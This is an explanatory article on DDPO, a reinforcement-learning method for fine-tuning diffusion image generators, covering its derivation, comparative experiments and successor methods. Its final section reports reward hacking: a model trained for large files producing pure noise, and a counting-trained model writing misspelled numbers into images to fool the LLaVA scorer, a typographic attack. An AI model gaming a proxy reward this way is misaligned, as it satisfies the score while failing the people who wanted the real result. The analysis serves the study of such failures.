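# DDPO: training diffusion models with reinforcement learning, and how the rewards were exploited

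## How DDPO applies reinforcement learning to a diffusion model

Denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO) is a method for training image generators with reinforcement learning. The generator makes images, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring images more likely. Kevin Black, Michael Janner, Yilun Du, Ilya Kostrikov and Sergey Levine, of the University of California, Berkeley, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described it in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and presented the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024. Their experiments start from Stable Diffusion v1.4, a public text-to-image model.

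Developers ordinarily train a diffusion model to imitate a collection of captioned pictures. Users usually want something else, such as a picture that looks good or, where diffusion models design molecules, a drug that works. Black and colleagues give file size as a simple example of this mismatch. Captions rarely mention file size, so a model trained on them cannot respond to a prompt that asks for a small file, even though any computer can measure the size of the result. They also cite earlier work in which fitting the training data more closely often made the pictures look worse.

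### Diffusion, rewards and divergence

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image by removing a little noise at each of many steps. To train one, developers take real images, add Gaussian noise in small doses until almost nothing else remains, and teach a neural network to undo the doses. Generation starts from pure noise, $x_T$, and works down to a finished image, $x_0$. At each denoising step the program draws a slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian distribution:

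$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal N\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

The network, with weights $\theta$, computes the mean $\mu_\theta$ from the current noisy image, the prompt $c$ and the step number $t$, and a fixed schedule sets the variance $\sigma_t^2$. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion run this process on a compressed representation of the image to save computation (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*).

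A reward function is any procedure that assigns a single score to a finished image and its prompt. In the DDPO experiments, the scores came from file size (small or large), a predictor of human aesthetic ratings, and a vision-language model, which takes an image and answers in text. Most rewards of practical interest are proxy rewards, which stand in for what people want but match it only partly. Reward overoptimization, which many papers call reward hacking, is continuing to train after a higher proxy reward no longer means a better result.

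One common measure of how far training has moved a model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb E_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right]$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model, meaning the pretrained generator before any reward training. It averages, over the trained model's own images, the logarithm of how much likelier they have become than they were under the base model. It is zero when the two distributions agree. Some methods subtract it from the reward as a penalty, but DDPO does not.

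### The objective and its missing likelihood

DDPO sets out to maximize the expected reward of the final image over a chosen set of prompts:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{c\sim p(c),\ x_0\sim p_\theta(x_0\mid c)}\big[r(x_0,c)\big]$$

In words: pick a prompt at random, generate an image for it, score the image, and make the average score as high as possible.

Improving $J$ by gradient ascent requires estimating how a small change in the weights would change $J$. One option is to differentiate the reward by backpropagating through every denoising step. This requires a reward with a usable gradient, which the size of a compressed file does not have. Fan and Lee (2023) also note in *Optimizing DDPM Sampling with Shortcut Fine-Tuning* that backpropagating through so many steps takes a lot of memory and that the gradients can vanish or explode.

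The alternative is to leave the reward alone and raise the probability of images that scored well. This requires the likelihood of a finished image, and a diffusion model does not provide one. The same picture can arise along countless different paths from noise, and its likelihood is the sum over all of them:

$$p_\theta(x_0\mid c)=\int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;dx_{1:T}$$

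With 50 steps, the integral runs over 50 intermediate images at once, each an array of thousands of numbers, and there is no practical way to compute it exactly. A language model, by contrast, can compute the exact probability of any text it has written. Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, attribute much of the difficulty of extending reinforcement learning from text to images to this difference.

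### Reward-weighted regression

The simplest way around the integral changes ordinary diffusion training very little. In reward-weighted regression (RWR), the program draws images from the current model, scores them, and then runs the usual denoising loss on those images with more weight on the ones that scored well. It can repeat the cycle with the updated model. Black and colleagues tried two weightings:

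$$w_{\text{RWR}}=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\big(\beta\, r(x_0,c)\big),\qquad w_{\text{sparse}}=\mathbb 1\big[r(x_0,c)\ge C\big]$$

$\beta$ controls how sharply the exponential weights favor high rewards, and $Z$ normalizes them. The threshold version gives the same weight to every image with a reward of at least $C$ and discards the rest. The experiments used $\beta = 0.2$, a $C$ that excluded the lowest-scoring 90 percent of images for each prompt, and 10,000 images per round.

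RWR relies on two approximations. First, weighting a log-likelihood by exponentiated rewards only approximately maximizes the expected reward, subject to a limit on KL divergence. Second, RWR replaces the log-likelihood with the denoising loss, which is derived from a lower bound on it. Black and colleagues therefore say that RWR lacks a theoretical justification for diffusion models and optimizes $J$ "only very approximately."

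### Denoising as a series of decisions

RWR treats generating an image from a prompt as a single action. DDPO instead records the sequence of denoising steps and treats it as a Markov decision process, the standard formal setting of reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward.

| Element | In the denoising process |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt $c$, the step number $t$ and the current noisy image $x_t$ |
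| Action | The next, slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ |
| Policy (the probability of each action in a given state) | The model's own denoising distribution, $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$ |
| Transition to the next state | Deterministic: $x_{t-1}$ becomes the current image, the step number falls by one, the prompt stays |
| Starting state | A random prompt and pure Gaussian noise |
| Reward | $r(x_0,c)$ after the last step, zero at every step before it |

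In this decision process, the action is the next state, so the same action always has the same result, whereas a robot's surroundings may respond to the same action in different ways. After the starting noise, all the randomness comes from the policy. Every reward except the last is zero, so the total reward along a path equals the score of the finished image, and maximizing it is the same as maximizing $J$.

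What the longer description buys is a likelihood that a computer can evaluate. The distribution of the finished image is arbitrarily complicated, but each step on the way is a plain Gaussian, with log-likelihood

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=-\frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{constant}$$

The program stores $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$ when it samples them. To compute the exact likelihood of that denoising step, it feeds $x_t$ to the network, which predicts a mean, and measures the distance from that mean to the stored $x_{t-1}$. This requires no integration.

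This requires some randomness in each step. Many samplers have none, so the starting noise fully determines the picture. The variance of each step is then zero and, as Choi and colleagues point out, the Gaussian degenerates. The problem became pressing with flow-matching models, a newer family of generators that normally sample deterministically. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reused DDPO's decision process for these models, but first had to build a noisy sampler that keeps the same distribution of images at every noise level. Because each step was then Gaussian, they could also compute its KL divergence from the base model exactly, as the squared distance between the two models' means divided by twice the variance.

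### Two estimates of the gradient

The derivation starts from the probability of an entire path, which is the product inside the integral above. Writing $J$ as an average over paths and using the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$ gives an average of $r(x_0,c)$ times the gradient of the path's log-probability. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The starting noise drops out because it does not depend on the weights, and what remains is

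$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\left[\,r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right]$$

The right-hand side no longer contains the intractable likelihood of the finished image. A program can estimate this expression by generating a batch of images, keeping their paths, and averaging. Black and colleagues call this variant DDPO$_{\text{SF}}$, after the score function estimator, which reinforcement learning researchers also know as REINFORCE. It is a policy gradient method, which makes sampled actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. For a Gaussian step, a positive reward moves the network's predicted mean toward the image that the program sampled, and a negative reward moves it away.

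Black and colleagues credit this derivation to Fan and Lee, who wanted diffusion models to produce realistic images in 10 steps instead of 1,000. Their reward came from a critic, a function trained to distinguish generated data from real data. They proved that gradient descent on the gap the critic measured was equivalent to a policy gradient, and noted that the method uses the critic's value but not its gradient. DDPO replaces the critic with an arbitrary reward function, so the goal no longer has to involve matching a dataset.

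DDPO$_{\text{SF}}$ is wasteful, since the average must run over paths from the current weights. After one update the weights have changed and the batch is out of date. The other variant, DDPO$_{\text{IS}}$, reuses each batch for several updates by importance sampling, a correction for drawing samples from the wrong distribution:

$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\mathbb E_{\theta_{\text{old}}}\left[\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;r(x_0,c)\right],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

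Here $\theta_{\text{old}}$ denotes the weights that generated the batch. The ratio $\rho_t$ gives a step more weight if the updated model is more likely to take it than the old model was. At the first update, all the ratios equal 1 and the two estimators give the same result. Afterward the correction is only approximate, because each step's ratio doesn't account for how changes at other steps alter the path. The error grows as the updated model moves further from the old one.

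Clipping limits that movement. DDPO takes it from proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which at each step maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

where $\hat A$ is the normalized reward and $\epsilon$ the clip range. Suppose an image scored well, so $\hat A$ is positive. Training raises the probability of its steps until a ratio passes $1+\epsilon$. Beyond that the expression goes flat, and that step stops contributing to the gradient. For a badly scoring image the same happens once the ratio has fallen below $1-\epsilon$. This is weaker than a hard limit, because updates from other images can still carry a ratio past the boundary.

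Later experiments have weakened the case for exact step-by-step likelihoods. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with policy gradients, but estimated the likelihood from the finished image alone, using the same kind of bound that makes RWR approximate. They trained on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. They reached 0.95 with 4.6 times the efficiency of Flow-GRPO, which uses step-by-step likelihoods, as DDPO does. The final scores hardly differed (0.96 against 0.95 for their best step-by-step run), so the gain was in computing time. Clipping also made little difference to their results. DDPO's algebra still holds, but these results suggest that the bound handicapped RWR less than the 2023 argument implied.

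### The training recipe

In each round, Black and colleagues generated 256 images, using 50 denoising steps for each. DDPO$_{\text{IS}}$ split the images into four batches of 64 and made one update per batch, summing the gradients from all 50 steps. DDPO$_{\text{SF}}$ made a single update from all 256. They trained only the denoising network and kept the text encoder and autoencoder frozen. A run of 50,000 images, or about 195 rounds, took roughly four hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

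The clip range was 0.0001, which the DDPO paper describes as very small for reinforcement learning. Once a step's probability has risen by more than 0.01%, raising it further no longer improves the training objective. An increase of 0.01% at each of 50 steps compounds to about 0.5% for the whole path.

DDPO normalizes the rewards before using them in the update. For each prompt, it keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the rewards, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Some prompts are easier than others, and without this adjustment a mediocre picture for an easy prompt could be reinforced more than an excellent picture for a hard one. Subtracting a mean that does not depend on the image being scored makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. Fan and Lee also subtract a baseline, but theirs is learned. Dividing by the standard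 deviation enlarges the updates for prompts whose scores are close together. Choi and colleagues say these tend to be the prompts that are too easy or too difficult, and they left the division out. Keeping separate statistics for each prompt may also work less well as the number of prompts grows. Deng (2024), in *PRDP*, found DDPO stable on about 400 prompts but unstable on larger numbers.

The last ingredient concerns classifier-free guidance, a technique that text-to-image models rely on for good pictures. At every step the network makes one prediction of the noise with the prompt, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$, and another without it, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, and the sampler combines them:

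$$\tilde\epsilon=w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)+(1-w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

With the weight $w=5$ that Black and colleagues used, the guided prediction is five times the prompted prediction minus four times the unprompted one, which exaggerates the prompt's effect. When they trained only the prompted prediction, performance fell rapidly after the first round. They suspected that each update unbalanced the combination, so the next round had to learn from worse samples. They fixed this by using the guided prediction in training as well as in sampling. In their test with threshold-weighted RWR, guided training made no difference after one round but became essential in later ones. Choi and colleagues have since trained without any guidance, which halves the computation needed for sampling. When they used step-by-step likelihoods, though, the guided run still scored higher on GenEval, 0.95 against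 0.92.

### A worked update

As a hypothetical example, suppose the model generates four images for one prompt, they score 5, 6, 6 and 7, and the prompt has no earlier scores. The mean is 6. The squared deviations from it average 0.5, so the standard deviation is about 0.71. The normalized rewards are therefore about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41.

For the image that scored 7, the update raises the probability of each of its 50 denoising steps. If the network predicted 0.50 for some entry of the latent image at one step, and the random draw came out at 0.53, the update moves the prediction toward 0.53, which makes the same draw more likely next time. If the same thing had happened while generating the image that scored 5, the update would move the prediction down, away from 0.53. The two images that scored 6 add nothing to the gradient, but the probabilities of their steps may still change somewhat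 because the same weights generate all four images.

All 50 steps of an image get the same multiplier, whether they helped or not. In the image that scored 7, an early step that made the image worse gets as much credit as the later step that corrected it. Only averaging over many images separates the helpful steps from the harmful ones. Flow-GRPO inherited this approach and scores only the final image of each path, as *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) describes.

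With $\beta=0.2$, RWR would instead give the same four images exponential weights of about 0.20, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.30, so training would still imitate the worst image, but with less emphasis. A threshold of 7 would keep only the best image. Neither scheme pushes the model away from any image.

The derivation guarantees that the score function estimator, averaged over enough samples, points in the direction that raises $J$ fastest. Clipping, reusing batches and dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards make the practical version depart somewhat from that direction, but it still optimizes the reward that the developer wrote down. That reward enters the calculation only as a number that multiplies the update. If the scoring program gave the fourth image a 7 by mistake, the image's 50 steps still gain exactly as much probability as they would if the score were correct. Better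 gradient estimates would not fix this, because the error is in $r$, which the method takes as given.

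## What the controlled comparisons measured

DDPO does not define the reward itself, so every experiment with it begins by choosing a program to score the images. Black and colleagues used four, ranging from a file-size calculation to an assessment by a vision-language model.

### The four rewards

For the two simplest rewards, Black and colleagues fixed the resolution at 512 by 512 pixels, so the size of the saved JPEG file depended only on how well the picture compressed. The large-file reward is the file size in kilobytes, and the small-file reward is the negative of that size, as they explain in a blog post.

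The aesthetic reward comes from the LAION aesthetics predictor, a small model that estimates how highly people would rate a picture. CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, first summarizes the picture as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the predictor outputs a weighted sum of those numbers. Its developer fitted the weights to 176,000 human ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. Most of the highest-rated images contained artwork.

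For prompt alignment, the vision-language model LLaVA receives the generated image with the question "what is happening in this image?" and writes a short description. A second program, BERTScore, compares the description with the prompt. It represents each word as a vector that depends on the word's context. The recall version, which DDPO used, finds the closest word in the description for every word in the prompt, and averages the similarities:

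$$r(x_0,c)=\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i\in c}\ \max_{j\in d}\ u_i\cdot v_j$$

Here $d$ is the description, $|c|$ is the number of words in the prompt, and $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the word vectors, scaled to length 1. If the prompt is "a dolphin riding a bike" and LLaVA describes a dolphin swimming, "bike" has no close match and the score drops. A description that also mentions a beach loses little, because recall does not penalize extra words. Details of the picture affect the score only if LLaVA mentions them.

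| Reward | Score | Source of the score | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small file | Minus the JPEG size | Fixed rule | 398 animals |
| Large file | The JPEG size | Fixed rule | 398 animals |
| Aesthetic quality | Predicted human rating | Model trained on human ratings | 45 common animals |
| Prompt alignment | BERTScore recall | Two pretrained models | 45 common animals, each with 3 activities |

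The file-size scores are exact, but the two learned rewards can misjudge an image. Only the alignment reward depends on the prompt, so a picture of a cat generated for the prompt "a dog" could still earn a top score on the other three.

### DDPO against reward-weighted regression

Black and colleagues compared both DDPO estimators with both RWR weightings on the file-size and aesthetic rewards. They left out the alignment reward to keep LLaVA's behavior from affecting the comparison. They plotted average reward against the number of images scored, because scoring often takes the most resources in practice.

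DDPO clearly outperformed RWR on all three rewards. DDPO$_{\text{IS}}$ did slightly better than DDPO$_{\text{SF}}$, probably because it makes more updates per round. The two RWR weightings performed about equally well.

DDPO may have done about ten times as much gradient computation as RWR for the same number of scored images. DDPO computes a gradient for each of an image's 50 denoising steps, or 2.5 million gradients over 50,000 images. RWR needed five rounds to reach 50,000 images and made 400 updates per round, with 128 images in each update. If it used one random noise level per image, as ordinary diffusion training does, it computed about 256,000 gradients. Comparing the methods at an equal number of scores is fair for a developer who pays for each score, but it doesn't show which method would do better with equal computation.

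RWR's much larger rounds also meant that it trained mostly on images from an outdated version of the model. To check whether this explained the gap, Black and colleagues varied how often RWR resampled. More frequent resampling helped up to a point and then hurt, and RWR did not reach DDPO's final scores at any setting. But they kept the number of updates per round constant, so smaller rounds also meant more passes over fewer images, and overfitting could account for some of the decline.

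Stale data alone probably does not explain DDPO's lead over RWR. The experiment leaves at least two other possible explanations. DDPO uses exact likelihoods for each step, and it pushes the model away from poor images, which RWR never does. Black and colleagues attribute the gap to RWR's two layers of approximation. However, Choi and colleagues later succeeded with an approximate likelihood inside a policy gradient, which makes the push away from poor images look more important than it did in 2023.

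The result has held up on a newer model. Liu and colleagues gave several methods the same number of images per prompt and changed only the update rule. RWR did not improve with training, but fine-tuning on the best image of each group and learning from pairs of better and worse images both did. Their policy gradient method, Flow-GRPO, beat all the others.

The DDPO curves show only the reward that training maximized, except in a small comparison with DPOK, a concurrent method, where Black and colleagues also applied a second scorer. The curves establish which algorithm raises a given score fastest, but not whether people would prefer the resulting pictures.

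In the sample images, the model trained to produce small files removed backgrounds and smoothed what remained, while the model trained to produce large files added fine noise and sharp edges. The model trained for aesthetic quality turned naturalistic pictures into artistic drawings, according to the January 2024 version of the paper (the 2023 blog post relied on a faulty copy of the scorer). Black and colleagues picked the checkpoints for these samples by hand, taking the last one before each model began to deteriorate, so the samples show what each method can produce when someone stops training in time.

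### Guiding a model without training it

The aesthetic predictor, unlike a file size, has a usable gradient, so a developer could also use it to steer the sampler without changing the model's weights. Classifier guidance, the original technique of this kind, adjusts the image at each denoising step to raise a classifier's score. It needs a classifier that works on noisy images. Universal guidance avoids this requirement by scoring the clean image that the model predicts at each step.

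Black and colleagues compared universal guidance with a DDPO model trained on 20,000 scored images. They generated 50 images for the prompt "wolf" with each method.

| Method | Mean aesthetic score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.95 | 0.03 |
| Universal guidance | 6.14 | 0.05 |
| DDPO | 6.63 | 0.03 |

Universal guidance raised the score by 0.19 and DDPO raised it by 0.68. The standard errors are small enough to rule out chance for the prompt tested, "wolf", but they don't measure how the gap varies across prompts. "Wolf" was also one of DDPO's training prompts. Universal guidance ran with settings recommended for a different task, style transfer, so tuning them might have narrowed the gap.

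The test used only one prompt because universal guidance was slow. It took almost two minutes per image on an Nvidia A100 processor, compared with four seconds for ordinary sampling. DDPO requires a lot of computation for training, but afterward it generates images as quickly as the base model.

### Scenes the base model could not draw

For the alignment reward, Black and colleagues combined the 45 animals with "riding a bike", "playing chess" and "washing dishes" to make 135 prompts. They trained only with DDPO$_{\text{IS}}$, the best method in the earlier comparison. The pictures came to match their prompts much better but also drifted toward a cartoon style. The BERTScore rose less visibly. Black and colleagues note that a small change in this score can correspond to a large difference in relevance, so it is hard to judge from the curve alone how much the pictures improved.

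The base model never succeeded at some of these prompts, including "a dolphin riding a bike". A policy gradient can only reinforce pictures that the model produces. If every picture for a prompt fails equally, subtracting the mean reward leaves zeros, so those pictures contribute nothing to the update. But one network draws all 135 scenes, so reinforcing pictures of other animals on bikes also changes what it draws for the dolphin prompt. Eventually it may draw a few dolphins on bikes, and training can then reinforce those pictures directly.

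Black and colleagues conclude that such prompts could improve only through learning shared across prompts. The argument is plausible, but they report no run on the dolphin prompt alone. BERTScore also gives partial credit, so a failed picture with a dolphin beside a bike might still score higher than one with a dolphin in the sea. A run on that prompt alone would then have had some signal to learn from.

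The alignment model also improved on animals and activities it had not trained on, such as "a capybara washing dishes" and "a duck taking an exam". The evidence for this is a set of sample images. For the aesthetic reward, Black and colleagues tracked the average score on 38 new animals and on 50 everyday objects, such as toasters and coffee cups. The improvement carried over very well to the animals and less well to the objects.

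Raising the aesthetic score on new prompts is a fairly easy test of generalization. The predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so the same change of style in all the model's images would raise the score for toasters as well as wolves.

Liu and colleagues ran harder tests with Flow-GRPO on GenEval, where the score does depend on the prompt. After the model trained on 60 classes of object, its score on 20 unseen classes rose from 0.64 to 0.90. After it trained on prompts for two to four objects, its score on prompts for five or six rose from 0.13 to 0.48. Its counting improved beyond the range it trained on, but it still got most of the larger counts wrong. On a separate benchmark with different objects and relations, its score for object positions rose from 0.285 to 0.545, while its texture score fell slightly, from 0.734 to 0.724.

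### From hundreds of prompts to 100,000

Black and colleagues acknowledge that their images covered a narrow range, mostly animals, some of them doing things. In 2024, Deng and colleagues tested a much wider range. They compared DDPO with their own method, PRDP (proximal reward difference prediction), giving each the same number of scored images. They first trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 on 45 prompts of the form "A painting of a [animal]", and then on more than 100,000 varied prompts. The rewards were HPSv2 and PickScore, two models that predict which images people prefer.

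| Training prompts | Reward | Base model | DDPO | PRDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | HPSv2 | 0.2855 | 0.3398 | 0.3471 |
| 45 | PickScore | 0.2179 | 0.2664 | 0.2700 |
| Over 100,000 | HPSv2 | 0.2685 | 0.2464 | 0.3175 |
| Over 100,000 | PickScore | 0.2092 | 0.2032 | 0.2424 |

The scores are for prompts from the training set. When trained on 45 prompts, DDPO and PRDP scored similarly. When trained on more than 100,000, DDPO scored below the model it started from, and some of its images were irrelevant to the prompt or pure noise. Deng and colleagues also tested both large-scale models on five sets of unseen prompts. Across the 12 combinations of reward and prompt set, DDPO scored below the base model in 10, and PRDP scored above the base model in all 12.

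A likely reason is that DDPO relies on a running average for each prompt. The large run had 1,000 rounds with 64 prompts each, or 64,000 draws from a pool of more than 100,000 prompts. Most prompts came up once or never, so the running averages were based on almost no history.

PRDP removes the need for an average by comparing images in pairs. It starts from a standard result about maximizing reward with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. For the best possible model $p^*$, every denoising path $\bar x$ satisfies

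$$\log\frac{p^*(\bar x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\bar x\mid c)}=\frac{r(x_0,c)}{\beta}-\log Z(c)$$

No program can compute the normalizing term $Z(c)$ in practice, but it depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the equation for one image from the equation for another image with the same prompt makes it disappear:

$$\log\frac{p^*(\bar x^a\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\bar x^a\mid c)}-\log\frac{p^*(\bar x^b\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\bar x^b\mid c)}=\frac{r(x_0^a,c)-r(x_0^b,c)}{\beta}$$

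The left side is a sum of Gaussian log-likelihoods, which a program can compute exactly, as in DDPO. PRDP substitutes the current model for $p^*$ and trains it to minimize the squared difference between the two sides. In effect, the model learns to predict how much better one image scored than the other. Deng and colleagues proved that a model with no prediction error is the one that maximizes the penalized reward.

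The method still needed two techniques from reinforcement learning, clipping and fresh sampling. Without clipping, its images soon turned into meaningless noise, even with 45 prompts. A version that kept sampling new images matched the final score of a version trained on a fixed set after about a tenth of the training, and then kept improving.

### Normalizing within a group

The successors that now dominate went back to policy gradients and changed how they normalize the reward. They adapt group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from the training of language models. For each prompt, the program generates a group of $G$ images and compares each one with the rest of its group:

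$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The first time a prompt comes up, group normalization gives the same result that DDPO's per-prompt normalization would give for the same images. The results differ when the prompt comes up again, because DDPO then mixes in scores from earlier versions of the model. Group normalization needs no history, so it can work with prompts that appear only once, but it needs several images at a time for every prompt.

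Flow-GRPO, from Liu and colleagues, keeps DDPO's decision process and clipped objective, adds a KL penalty, and samples a group of 24 images per prompt. During training it uses only 10 denoising steps per image instead of the usual 40. The resulting images have blurred details and shifted colors, but they can still be compared within their group, and the update depends only on that comparison. Using fewer steps made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward.

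Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95, compared with 0.84 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In a second task, the model was rewarded for the share of characters it rendered correctly on a sign, and its accuracy rose from 59 to 92 percent. Liu and colleagues also checked image quality with measures they had not optimized, which the main DDPO comparisons did not do. After the GenEval training, the aesthetic score had fallen from 5.39 to 5.25.

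Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, made similar changes in the same month and extended the method to video. They trained on more than 10,000 prompts, with 12 images per prompt, all started from the same noise. To save computation, they updated the model on a random 60 percent of the denoising steps. When they combined several rewards, they normalized each one separately before adding them, because reward models use different scales. They left out the KL penalty after finding that it made little difference.

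The DanceGRPO paper compared its method with DDPO on Stable Diffusion v1.4, training separately for each reward. The score from HPS-v2.1, a later version of the preference predictor HPSv2, rose from 0.239 to 0.297 with DDPO and to 0.365 with DanceGRPO. The CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, rose from 0.363 to 0.381 with DDPO and to 0.421 with DanceGRPO. On rectified flows, a type of flow-matching model, DDPO's objective diverged every time.

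This comparison may understate DDPO. Xue and colleagues describe DDPO as normalizing rewards across all prompts, while the DDPO paper specifies separate statistics for each prompt. If they implemented it as they describe, their version lacked the per-prompt statistics, the part of DDPO most like group normalization. They changed the starting noise as well as the normalization, so the scores do not show how much each change contributed. As in the DDPO paper, they reported the same score that the models were trained to maximize. But they also had artists compare outputs from the trained and original models, using 240 prompts for images and 200 for each of two video tasks, and the artists preferred the trained models' outputs.

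Later work has largely adopted the group-based update. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) still defines denoising as DDPO did, but reports that recent methods have had more success with GRPO than with REINFORCE or proximal policy optimization, the algorithms behind DDPO's two variants. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes "explosive growth" in research around Flow-GRPO since mid-2025, with applications in video, 3D objects, speech and robot control. *OP-GRPO* (2026) builds on the group-based method by reusing images from older versions of the model and correcting for their age with importance sampling.

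The 2026 survey by Ma and colleagues places Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO in a new phase of the field, in which rewards come from checks that a program can run. That description fits the GenEval and sign-lettering rewards better than DanceGRPO's, which mostly came from learned predictors of human preference. The survey still lists three obstacles to practical use: fragile reward design, the difficulty of exploring so many possible images, and unstable training when rewards are sparse.

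## Reported cases of exploited and faulty rewards

Black and colleagues define reward overoptimization as earning a high reward while "moving too far away from the pretraining distribution to be useful." Their own experiments include four cases that may not all fit this definition. Training the model to make large image files eventually produced noise. Training on counting prompts produced written numbers instead of the right number of animals. Training for prompt alignment turned the pictures into cartoons, and the first aesthetic experiments used miscalculated scores.

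### Noise from the large-file reward

The model trained for large files at first still drew the animal named in the prompt, though it occasionally drew several subjects instead of one. With more training, the animal disappeared, leaving only high-frequency noise, in which neighboring pixels differ abruptly.

This result follows from how JPEG compression works. The algorithm divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, some gradual and some rapid. It then rounds the strength of each pattern. In a smooth patch of sky or fur, most rapid patterns round to zero and take up almost no space. In noise, far fewer round to zero, so the file is larger.

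The program measured file size correctly. But Black and colleagues wanted large files that still showed the animal, and the reward covered only the first half of that:

$$\text{rewarded: }\max\ \mathbb E[\operatorname{size}(x_0)]\qquad\qquad \text{wanted: }\max\ \mathbb E[\operatorname{size}(x_0)]\ \text{ with } x_0 \text{ still showing } c$$

The early pictures contained animals only because the base model already drew animals. Nothing in the reward favored keeping them.

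The DDPO run counts as overoptimization under the definition, even though it successfully optimized its reward by producing large files. The algorithm did what it was supposed to do, and a more efficient optimizer would have reached the noise sooner. But the definition also requires the images to be useful, which the reward did not measure. Noise might be useful for testing a storage system, but not to someone who typed "a horse" and wanted a picture of one.

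Black and colleagues do not specify how far from the base model is too far, or who decides what is useful. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) offers a test that is easier to apply, in which reward hacking occurs when scores rise while people judge the images to be worse. The noise would presumably count as reward hacking under that test too.

File size is an unusual reward because it doesn't measure image quality. The noise therefore shows what can happen to anything a reward leaves out, but it is weaker evidence about rewards meant to measure quality. Those rewards can also give high scores to defective images. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines rewards for aesthetics, human preference and agreement with the prompt, and identifies images with visible artifacts as a common failure across different reward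 models.

### Writing the number instead of drawing it

Black and colleagues used DDPO to train a diffusion model on prompts of the form "n animals", with LLaVA assessing the images. They wanted the model to draw the right number of animals, but it learned to add lettering that loosely resembled the number. Training reinforced the lettering because it fooled LLaVA. In one example, the words "sixx ttutttas" appear above a picture of eight turtles.

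This is a typographic attack, in which writing inside an image changes how a model interprets the image. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, investigated such attacks on CLIP after discovering that it used text to classify pictures. They found individual units in CLIP that respond to the same idea in several forms. According to OpenAI's summary, one unit responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and a drawing of Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$", so adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog can make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. The Decoder describes an apple that CLIP classified as an iPod because of a handwritten note on it with the word "iPod".

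A model that describes images benefits from being able to read, since many pictures contain signs and labels. But this lets an image convey "six" either by showing six animals or by containing the word. Drawing exactly six turtles requires getting the whole picture right, while adding a caption, even a misspelled one, affects only a small part of it. If a few sampled images happen to contain lettering and score above average, the policy gradient makes such lettering more likely. The attack can therefore arise without anyone planning it and without the training program having access to LLaVA's internal workings.

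Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, measured how easily text in a picture misleads LLaVA-v1.5, a later version of the model that uses CLIP's image encoder. They printed a random wrong number on each of 380 pictures and asked the model to choose the correct count from a list. Accuracy fell from 74.4 to 40.0 percent, and on a larger set of 5,000 pictures it fell from 88.6 to 62.1 percent. They did not adapt the text to each picture. But DDPO scores many images and reinforces those that score well, so it may find more effective text.

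Cheng and colleagues also found that the loss of accuracy depends on the question. When they asked LLaVA to describe the picture in detail before answering, the loss on counting shrank from 34.4 to 20.2 percentage points. CLIP also became much more accurate when the possible answers included descriptions such as a cat with the word "dog" written on it. They conclude that the image encoder registers both the object and the writing, but the writing draws attention away from the object when the question gives little guidance.

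Black and colleagues attribute the turtle result to a weakness in LLaVA, but BERTScore may have contributed, because it does not penalize extra words in the description. If LLaVA had accurately described the image as "eight turtles below the words six turtles", every word of the prompt "six turtles" would still have had a match. The image could therefore have scored well even with a more accurate vision-language model.

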